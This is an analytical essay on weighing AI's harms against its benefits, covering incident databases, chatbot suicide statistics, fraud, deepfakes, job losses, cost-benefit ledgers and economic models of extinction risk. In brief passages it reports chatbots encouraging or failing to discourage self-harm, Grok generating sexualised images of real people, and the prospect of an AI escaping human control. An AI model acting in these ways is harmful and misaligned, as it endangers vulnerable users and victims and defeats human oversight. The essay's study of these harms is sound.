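Incident databases collect public reports of harm from AI. Editors of the AI Incident Database check news articles that contributors send in. The database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger database, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which had about 18,935 entries in November 2026. It uses LLMs to sort news stories into incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, in which it could have, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology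 of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that such counts mix three quantities:

$$
\text{recorded incidents} = \text{use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}
$$

The 55% rise in incidents recorded by the AI Incident Database could come from more use of AI, a larger share of incidents being recorded, or more harm per use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025 and the recorded share stayed the same, incidents per use fell by about 22%.

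The share of harms that gets recorded depends on journalists and a few enthusiasts. Of the 5,866 submissions that the AI Incident Database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes a prolific contributor who stopped looking for articles about an incident when they ran out of time. Press attention also shifts with trends. The OECD notes that incidents seem to get more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

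Journalists rarely report slow harms, because they produce no single event to cover. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that, for this reason, its sources probably undercount growing dependence on a chatbot.

Some entries don't describe harms. The OECD's *AI Systems Enable Early Wildfire Detection and Response in Western US* describes cameras in Arizona and Colorado that helped crews contain fires early. According to its AI-generated explanation, this counts as an AI incident because the cameras "directly prevented harm", although the OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to harm. Newer entries mention a separate "Beneficial Use" class, which may prevent this mistake.

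A single entry can also far outweigh the rest. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They counted 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries that each summarised many conversations, and one of those covered statistics that OpenAI published about its own users.

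### Suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this meant about 1.2 million people a week. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, which would mean 1.8 million people a week if the share hasn't changed.

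The estimate comes from a system that flags conversations. OpenAI warns that some flags are false and that small changes in measurement can shift the result a lot. If the true share were 0.10%, and the system caught 90% of those people but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, the estimate would be 0.15% and 40% of the flags would be false.

The figure should also be compared with the rate in the general population. In 2023, 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan, according to the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. If each of them planned for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week. If planning typically lasted five or six weeks, the weekly share would be about 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world, and many people who plan suicide never mention it to a chatbot. So the 0.15% can't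 show whether ChatGPT's users are more suicidal than other people.

Counting conversations about suicide does not show whether they helped or hurt. About 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, according to the World Health Organization. At that rate, roughly 110,000 of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Raising their risk by 1% would cause about 1,100 more deaths a year, and lowering it by 1% would prevent as many. Either effect would be too small to see in national death statistics.

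Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots respond badly by applying the 0.15% to American users of all the main assistants and using OpenAI's ratings of its models' answers. They estimated that Americans had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024, and that the chatbots responded poorly in 2.4 million of them. For 2025, they estimated 12 million conversations, with poor responses in 4 million. The share of poor responses fell from 60% to a third, but their number rose by two-thirds.

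The numbers of poor responses are probably much too high, because the ratings come from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. The company warns that error rates on them don't represent ordinary use. The estimated tripling of conversations reflects only growth in users, because OpenAI published the 0.15% figure once and Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every month. They also note that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

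To measure how a new safety feature affects health, OpenAI could give it to randomly chosen users first, and researchers could compare later self-harm between the groups. Suppose 2% of the people ChatGPT's system flags would need hospital treatment for self-harm within a year without the feature. By the formula used for drug trials, detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 75,000 people in each group. The system flags more than ten times that many every week. Consent and privacy would be the hard parts, because researchers would have to link users to their medical records.

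### Lawsuits and trials

The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* describes a family's allegation that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. In January 2026, CNN reported that Google and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, had agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. Transcripts in such cases can show that a chatbot answered terribly, which is reason enough to fix it. But lawsuits can't show how common the harm is, because a settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused it, and someone whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue.

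*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the most direct test of everyday use, a trial of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The trial randomly assigned them to stop for two weeks or, as a control, for one day. The longer break made people less lonely and increased their contact with others. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result doesn't mainly reflect people with romantic attachments to a chatbot. The effect may have come from participants asking colleagues or friends for help instead.

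The trial excluded anyone who wouldn't stop for $40 a week, which probably left out the most attached users. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for a study may expect to feel better. Two weeks is too short to show whether the effect lasts.

Another trial added a chatbot instead of removing one. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

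Surveys are weaker evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because people spent less time with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second survey, and unhappy people may be more likely to keep a companion. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites conflicting studies, several that link companion chatbots to loneliness and two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

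An average near zero can hide serious harm to a few people. If 1% of users lost one point of life satisfaction on a scale of 0 to 10 and the other 99% gained 0.01, the average would barely change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of, pathological emotional dependence on chatbots. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. Some of them also show signs of suicidal planning, so adding the percentages for the two groups would count those people twice.

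### Fraud and deepfakes

The best current count of AI-related fraud comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). In 2025 people filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion lost across all complaints. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI had not published such a figure before, so there are no earlier figures to show a trend.

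Fake emergencies, in which a criminal may clone the voice of a relative in distress, get the most attention but account for a small part of the total losses. Victims lost about $5 million to them, compared with $632 million to fake investments. The harm was more concentrated among people aged 60 or over, who filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39% of the losses, an average of $112,000 each.

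The $893 million could be too low, because some victims don't complain and, as the FBI says, many don't realise how far AI was involved. It could also be too high as a measure of what AI added, because criminals would have stolen some of the money with older methods. An estimate therefore needs three factors:

| Factor | Central guess | Could be wrong by a factor of | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, including unreported ones | $30 billion | 1.5 | $20–45 billion |
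| Share of losses involving AI | 10% | 2.5 | 4–25% |
| Share that would not have happened without AI | 40% | 2 | 20–80% |

The FBI's figures anchor the low ends of the first two rows, and everything else is a judgement. Multiplying the central guesses gives $1.2 billion a year. Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives $0.16 billion to $9 billion, but that requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is

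$$
u = \exp\sqrt{(\ln 1.5)^2 + (\ln 2.5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 3.4
$$

so a fair range is about $0.35 billion to $4 billion. Mengesha and colleagues treat uncertainty in a similar way, and they decline to give any estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also declined to judge whether deepfake scams are getting worse, because nobody records the attempts that fail.

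Analysts usually give a thief's gain no weight, even though stolen money is a transfer. The estimate leaves out the victims' distress. It also leaves out the harm to people whom criminal gangs traffic to Southeast Asia and force to run investment scams, though most of that harm would exist without AI.

Sexual deepfakes are different because most of the harm would not have happened without AI. Faking a convincing photograph used to take skill, so few of the people who now make these images could have made them before. In January 2026, TIME cited an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. That would be about 160,000 a day, though one woman may appear in many of them. The number of victims has to come from surveys, which will miss anyone who hasn't found out.

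### First jobs

Counts of jobs lost to AI often begin with company announcements. The OECD's AI incident monitor includes 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas. But Qantas is moving the work to the consultancy Accenture in India, and companies were outsourcing office work long before ChatGPT. Some cuts also don't last. Another entry cites a survey in which employers later asked 19.1% of the American workers they had replaced with AI to return.

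Forecasts of total harm also need to be compared with the number of people who could be affected. The head of Germany's employment agency warned in November 2026 that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, while new jobs would appear elsewhere. Germany has about 46 million workers, so the predicted loss is roughly 0.1% of jobs a year.

The strongest evidence of harm to young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It compares younger and older workers in occupations that AI affects more and less, using monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company. After late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most affected occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to the others. The comparison controls for anything that affected all of a firm's workers equally, but it can't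 rule out causes that affected junior staff most, such as technology companies correcting their pandemic over-hiring.

If 2.5 million Americans of that age, to use a round figure, worked in the most affected occupations, a 13% fall would mean 325,000 fewer jobs. The low end of the range is close to zero, as in the Danish pay records. However, that study surveyed people who already had jobs, so it would miss graduates whom nobody hired. The true figure may also be lower than 325,000 because some of these young people found other work.

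Even those who find other work may lose income. Canadian research found that people who graduated in recessions earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap took about ten years to close. If the same happened to 325,000 people who would otherwise have earned $50,000 a year, they would lose about $7 billion in total. Part of that money would go to employers and customers, as with translators' pay.

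### Multiplying small effects by large populations

If each of 250 million Americans spent one extra minute a week sifting through machine-written reviews, articles and search results, the lost time would be worth about $3.3 billion a year at $15 an hour. That is about 100 times the $32 million that California's wildfire cameras would save by preventing eight escaped fires.

The one-minute estimate is made up, however, and a critic could have chosen ten seconds or five minutes. Multiplying by 250 million also multiplies any error in the estimate by 250 million. Chatbots may also save people time on other searches.

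Measured effects have the same problem. The UK Treasury's guidance on wellbeing values one point of life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, at about £13,000 per person per year in 2019 prices. If assistants lowered the satisfaction of their 115 million American users by only 0.01 points, the harm would be

$$
115\text{ million} \times 0.01 \times £13{,}000 \approx £15\text{ billion a year}
$$

A trial about the size of the deactivation study could not detect this. People's answers have a standard deviation of about two points, so with 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.32 points either side of the estimate. If the trial found no difference, the result would still be consistent with anything from a loss of £480 billion a year to a gain of the same size.

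Suppose the trial instead found a fall of 0.1 points, well within the range of chance. Multiplying by 115 million users would turn this into a £150 billion harm. Defenders can turn a chance rise into a benefit in the same way. Multiplying the whole confidence interval, not just its middle, exposes both mistakes. Checking whether the researchers chose the outcome in advance also helps, since on average one in twenty unaffected outcomes will look statistically significant by chance.

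### Making an estimate from thin data

Analysts can value harms that have no market price by asking what people would pay to avoid them. Suppose a service that removes faked images cuts a woman's yearly risk of becoming the subject of a sexual deepfake by 1 in 1,000, and women would pay $20 a year for it on average. Avoiding one case is then worth $20,000, by the same reasoning as the value of a statistical life. People find such small risks hard to judge, and those with little money can't offer much, so the result is only a rough guide. When a product harms people who don't use it, analysts should ask what those people would pay for everyone to stop using it, as in the TikTok experiment.

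Sudden rule changes can provide natural experiments. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in November 2025. Researchers could compare users just under 18 with users who had just turned 18, since the two groups should otherwise be very similar. If those who lost access became less lonely than those who kept it, the chats were probably doing harm. The comparison would understate the effect if many of the younger users lied about their age or moved to another app.

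Staged roll-outs, in which a company releases a new feature to some users before others, are the best way to measure very small effects. Detecting a change of 0.01 points in life satisfaction would take about 640,000 people in each group. That is far more than a university can recruit, but the two groups together would make up only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Software companies already stage their releases. If they chose the first users at random and asked everyone the same few questions before and after, they could measure the effect on wellbeing at little extra cost. An independent body would need to hold the data, because a company that found harm would have a reason not to publish the results.

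## Combine the two sides into a judgement

Until companies run trials of that size, anyone judging a use of AI has to combine firm numbers with guesses. A fire agency knows how many alerts its cameras raised, but not how many of the fires they detected would have escaped control without them. Because a single total hides that difference, an analyst should keep the firm and doubtful entries apart, then work out which doubtful ones could change the decision.

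### Ranges and break-even points

Under the Green Book, analysts give a central estimate and a range from the lowest to the highest value an effect might reasonably take. They must also correct for optimism bias, planners' tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. They base the correction on how far similar projects missed their forecasts, but few AI projects have such a record yet.

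Some ranges are too wide to support a decision. The break-even calculation for the wildfire cameras gets round this, and it works for any unknown effect. If $K$ is the sum of the entries an analyst trusts and $U$ is the value of everything else, the option is worth choosing when

$$
K + U > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad U > -K
$$

It is enough to know whether $U$ is above or below $-K$. If the trusted entries add up to a loss of $5 million and the remaining benefits could hardly be worth less than $20 million, the option passes. The Green Book calls a threshold like $-K$ a switching value.

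Judging how likely $U$ is to exceed the threshold takes outside evidence. Without it, a defender can make any threshold look easy to meet, as when Live in the Future assumed that cameras would stop a $250 billion disaster. A net benefit above zero may also not be enough, so the Green Book has analysts calculate the value at which another option would become better.

Break-even analysis also shows when more research is worth paying for. A trial is worth nothing if its result couldn't change the decision. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a new chatbot feature does $50 million more good than harm, and a 30% chance that it does $100 million more harm than good. Releasing it has an expected value of 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100, or $5 million. If a trial could first reveal which case is true, the company would release the feature only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.7 × 50, or $35 million.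 The trial is therefore worth up to the difference, $30 million.

### A ledger for wildfire cameras

The Responsible AI Lab's *A Framework for AI* reviewed existing impact assessments, including Canada's official tool, and found that most identify risks but do little to measure benefits against the status quo. The Lab instead proposes 60 scored questions, but their scores, like SCSP's, can't be subtracted from one another.

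Here is a year of California's camera network, in money where possible:

| Entry | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fires the cameras found before any 911 call | 915 | Measured |
| Cost of the network | −$31 million | Estimated |
| Harm from the software's electricity | −$2,000 | Estimated |
| Escaped fires prevented | About 3 (0 to 27) | Estimated, weakly |
| Firefighting saved on those 3 fires | +$12 million to +$27 million | Estimated |
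| Homes, lives and smoke damage avoided | Positive | Unknown |
| Help to commanders during fires | Positive | Unknown |
| Crew time lost to false alarms | Negative | Unknown |

The harms and benefits with a money value add up to a net loss of $4 million to $19 million a year. At the official US value of a statistical life, the network would make up that loss by preventing between one death every three or four years and 1.3 deaths a year, or fewer if it also saves homes. That is plausible in California, so its benefits probably outweigh its harms. If it prevents no escaped fires, though, it has little benefit beyond the help it gives commanders.

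### A ledger for general-purpose assistants

This ledger covers all general-purpose assistants in the United States for a year. Several entries include other kinds of AI, because nobody publishes separate figures.

| Entry | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value to users beyond what they pay | +$8 billion to +$183 billion | Estimated from surveys |
| Better teaching, faster work, new proofs | Positive, partly counted above | Unknown |
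| Companies' profits or losses | Either sign | Unknown |
| Carbon and air pollution | Up to −$9 billion | Estimated |
| Losses in fraud complaints that mention AI | $893 million | Measured |
| Fraud that AI caused | −$0.35 billion to −$4 billion | Estimated |
| Lost first jobs | Up to −$7 billion, part of it a transfer | Estimated |
| Time lost to machine-written junk | Negative | Unknown |
| Sexual deepfakes | Negative | Unknown |
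| Loneliness, dependence and self-harm | Either sign | Unknown |

The harms with an estimate add up to at most $20 billion. Assistants are $163 billion ahead at the top of the range for users' value and $12 billion behind at the bottom. The bottom figure assumes that half of all users get no value, so a positive balance is much more likely. The entries with unknown values could still make the balance negative.

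To cancel the $163 billion benefit, the unknown harms would have to average about $1,400 for each of the 115 million users. The UK Treasury values a point of life satisfaction at roughly $17,000, so an average fall of 0.08 points per user would be enough. A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to detect a fall that small. Only harms that users overlook, or that fall on other people, should count towards the 0.08, because someone who knows that an assistant makes them lonelier has presumably already asked for less money to give it up.

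### Comparing options

Even if we could perfectly tally the harms and benefits of AI assistants, hardly anyone has to decide whether assistants as a whole are worth having. Governments and companies choose between narrower options, such as blocking a feature or taxing electricity. As with the shared laboratory, the whole can be worth having even if one part does more harm than good.

Suppose an assistant has three uses, with these invented yearly figures. Ordinary questions are worth $500 million to users and cause $20 million of harm. Long agent tasks are worth $200 million and cause $90 million of harm through power-station pollution. Sexualised images of real people are worth $1 million to those who make them and cause $60 million of harm. A filter that blocks the images would cost $10 million. If users had to pay for the pollution, they would give up agent tasks worth $10 million that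 cause $40 million of harm.

| Option | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Drop the assistant | 0 |
| Keep it as it is | 531 |
| Keep it and charge for pollution | 561 |
| Keep it and block the images | 580 |
| Block the images and charge for pollution | 610 |

The $531 million comes from comparing only two options, keeping the assistant and dropping it, and three others are better. The value users get from asking ordinary questions can't justify the images, because they would get that value without the images. A benefit justifies a harm only if people can't get the benefit without the harm, or if avoiding the harm would cost more than it is worth.

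Charging users suits harms that depend on the amount of use, because each user can judge whether a task is worth its price. A charge at the 12 cents per kilowatt-hour estimated earlier would add about 3 cents to the price of a demanding agent task and about a thousandth of that to a short question. The rate should vary by place, as the damage does. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes both taxes of this kind and resource caps, such as a limit on data centres' energy use. A cap limits the total, which a tax can't guarantee, but somebody then has to decide who gets the limited supply.

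Charging people a fee to make sexual deepfakes is a poor way to deal with them. The price would have to reflect the harm to each woman, which nobody can measure, and paying it would allow the maker to do something she never agreed to. A ban is better, provided that it blocks few harmless images.

### Whether many small effects can outweigh a few large ones

The ledgers count a few minutes saved for one person and a death for another in the same total. Some philosophers think this is a moral mistake, even when the numbers are accurate.

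The gas turbines in the earlier example cause 4.7 deaths a year among a million neighbours, a harm of $66 million a year. Suppose they power a data centre that has no cleaner source of electricity and gives 100 million people faster answers, worth $1 a year to each of them. The gains are then $34 million a year larger than the harm.

Alastair Norcross would accept the sum in principle. In a 1997 paper on headaches and human lives, he argued that preventing enough headaches can outweigh saving a life. Most people already accept something similar about roads. A much lower speed limit would save lives and mainly take up drivers' time, but few people think governments must impose one. Norcross also used a chain of comparisons. One death seems less bad than a great many slightly smaller harms, each of those is less bad than a great many harms that are slightly smaller still, and the chain eventually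 reaches headaches. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which comparison is wrong.

T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms and benefits across people. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a man trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks the rescuers should act at once, however many people are watching, because an action must be justifiable to each person separately and no single viewer has a complaint as serious as the trapped man's.

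On this view the turbines are wrong, because no user's $1 of convenience compares with a death. A defender could answer that nobody knows in advance who will die, so each neighbour bears only a small risk. But valued at the official price, that risk comes to about $66 a year for each neighbour, still far more than any user gains. Scanlon allows building projects that will probably injure some workers, if the builders take reasonable precautions. The operator would therefore have to show it had looked seriously for cleaner power.

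Alex Voorhoeve defends a position between the two in a 2014 paper. He adds up claims, but only those that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. Many people's lost legs could outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could. Faster answers would therefore not count against the deaths. If the data centre instead served hospitals, and closing it would leave thousands of people disabled, their claims would count and could outweigh the deaths. The difficulty is deciding how strong a claim must be to count. Voorhoeve also accepts that adding a third option can change which of two others is right, because it can change which claims count.

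The cameras pose the opposite problem, since they cost each of California's 39 million residents about 80 cents a year. If they save one life, Scanlon and Voorhoeve would fund them however many taxpayers share the cost. But a thousand such programmes would cost each resident $800 a year, a serious loss to a poor family, so we still have to add up the small costs.

Norcross's example shows that most people do add small gains together, but it is a weak defence of the turbines. The drivers who save time on fast roads also bear much of the risk, while the turbines' neighbours bear a risk for the convenience of strangers.

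### Poorer people and people who never agreed

An unweighted sum, like the compensation test, treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The Green Book lets analysts give more weight to gains and losses for poorer groups:

$$
\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{national median income}}{\text{group's median income}}\right)^{1.3}
$$

The 1.3 is an estimate of how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A group with half the median income gets a weight of 2.46, and a group with 1.5 times the median gets 0.59. If a data centre raises the poorer group's bills by $20 million and saves the richer group $30 million, society gains $10 million without weights but loses about $31 million with them. Analysts must present both results.

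Income weights shouldn't multiply the value of a statistical life. Using the same value for everyone already favours poorer people, who can't afford to pay as much to avoid a risk.

Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a weighted total blends efficiency with fairness. He also argues that the idea behind the weights rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, and would rather show who gains and loses and leave the weighing to politicians. Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* defends weights as a way to overcome a bias against people on low incomes. Publishing both the weighted and unweighted totals meets most of Cordes's objection, because readers can see whether weighting changes the sign. If it does, the verdict depends on a value judgement.

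Weighting harms and benefits doesn't account for whether the people harmed agreed to the risk. Much of the evidence on the value of a statistical life comes from workers who accept more dangerous jobs for higher pay. The turbines' neighbours get no extra pay and may never have heard of the risk. Giving every neighbour a veto would also stop most roads and hospitals. A more practical rule is to tell people, let them object before construction starts, and pay them. At $66 each, compensation would take two-thirds of the $100 million that users gain. If users won't pay that, their gain is probably smaller than the operator says. Consent can work as a veto when the harm falls on one known person, because that person can be asked. For example, someone who wants to make a sexual image of a woman can ask her.

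### Objections to pricing life and nature

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling made the best-known general case against cost-benefit analysis in *Priceless* (2004). They argue that people can't buy and sell lives, so pricing a life misrepresents what is at stake. They also argue that a river or a species matters beyond what anyone would pay for it, and that discounting makes deaths in later generations look trivial. Their most practical objection is that costs to industry are much easier to price than benefits to health and nature, so the totals are biased against protection.

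Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, defends the method by arguing that every safety rule implies a price for risk. If a rule costs $100 million for each death it prevents, the same money could prevent about seven deaths elsewhere at $14.2 million each. He also argues that numbers can correct people's tendency to fear vivid dangers too much and dull ones too little. Refusing to act until something is safe also has risks.

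Sunstein is right that a decision implies a price for a harm even when nobody states one. Ackerman and Heinzerling are right that effects without a price can be left out of the analysis, as when the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped pricing the health benefits of cleaner air. But some decisions don't need a price. A legislature can ban sexual deepfakes of real people without putting a dollar value on the distress they cause, because they have almost no benefits to weigh against it.

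Official procedures try not to overlook effects that have no price. Under the Green Book, analysts list them next to the priced ones in a summary table. When the main benefit has no price, analysts compare how much each option would cost to achieve it. They can also work out how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth for the option to break even, and then judge whether it is likely to be worth that much. An option whose priced costs exceed its priced benefits may still be the best choice.

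The American equivalent is Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, now back in its 2003 version. Under it, agencies describe the effects they can't put a monetary value on, and use the same break-even test when those effects could matter. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who complain that the required analysis ignores the goals of rules meant to redistribute money. Agencies also fall short of the guidance. *Guidance Is Not Enough* (Robinson, 2025) notes that many analyses of major rules lack reasonably complete estimates, and some don't quantify the benefits.

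### Rare and very large harms

A range of estimates usually leaves out disasters. The Green Book defines a P90 value as one that only a tenth of similar projects exceed, and warns that such figures often miss rare, extreme outcomes. For AI, the most extreme outcome would be a future system escaping human control and killing everyone.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much of that risk faster growth could justify. In his simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI raises consumption per person by a fraction $g$ and carries a probability $\delta$ of human extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as

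$$
\delta \times v < g
$$

where $v$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, that is about $250,000 divided by $40,000, or 6. If growth is 10% a year, the break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

Jones tries risks of 1% and 2%, which he says he made up. At 2%, people should never start the AI, but at 1% they should run it until they are so rich that $v$ reaches 10. The time this takes depends on $\gamma$, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When $\gamma$ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar, and when it is 2, the value falls to a quarter. The Green Book's estimate of $\gamma$ is 1.3, and putting it into Jones's formula gives the second row.

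| $\gamma$ | Consumption multiplies by | Years of running the AI | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.3 | 3.3 | 12 | 11% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Small changes in an assumption that nobody can measure precisely therefore change the acceptable risk from 2% to 33%. By the same formula, if AI adds only 0.15% a year to consumption, about what the Penn Wharton model projects for GDP, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 in 4,000 a year.

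In a second model, people take the whole risk once, at the start. When $\gamma$ is 2, they should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth. Even for infinite consumption, they should accept at most 7.1%, because more goods can make a life only so much better. If the AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer lives and extinction are both measured in years of life, so this benefit doesn't shrink as people get richer.

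Jones names two important omissions in the model. It ignores that delaying AI may give safety research time to lower the risk, and it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider extinction much worse, since it also prevents all future lives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a related model in which people spend more on safety as they see the danger grow, so the risk eventually falls. This result fails if countries don't cooperate, or if an AI's values become fixed before anyone notices the danger.

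Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study harms that are smaller than extinction but hard to undo. Their example is chatbots in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to remove even after finding that they harm learning. In the model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. They illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an expected wait of 20 years if it is, and even odds that a sector can't switch back afterwards. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence of safety, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 such years and about 3% after 40.

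Waiting therefore has value, and it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. On this path, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one. It takes almost 60 years if the new technology grows at 3.8%, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Companies adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest temporarily barring the technology from the sectors where it could do the most harm, and letting companies in other sectors decide whether to adopt it.

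The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on rough guesses, and on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not it uses the technology. If people discover the problems mainly by using it, a cautious early start in a few places is better than waiting. The sounder lesson is to treat reversible uses differently from irreversible ones. A fire service can switch off its smoke detection at any time, so it has little reason to delay using it.

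Delaying AI can also lead to more deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI that far exceeds human abilities to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, and such an AI might cure ageing and disease. A reader's summary, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, notes that Bostrom assumes a life of about 1,400 years if all goes well. On that assumption, someone with 40 years left would gain life expectancy even at a 97% risk of death (1 − 40/1,400). Bostrom counts only people alive today, and cautions that other important factors would also affect the best timing. Under a wide range of assumptions, he favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full use. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case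 for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

The two sides disagree about whether a delay would lower the risk of extinction enough to outweigh the deaths AI could have prevented in the meantime. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.8% of everyone alive. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would, on average, save more of today's people than it would let die if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. If AI would have prevented only half of them, the threshold is 0.4 points, and it is much lower for anyone who also counts future generations.
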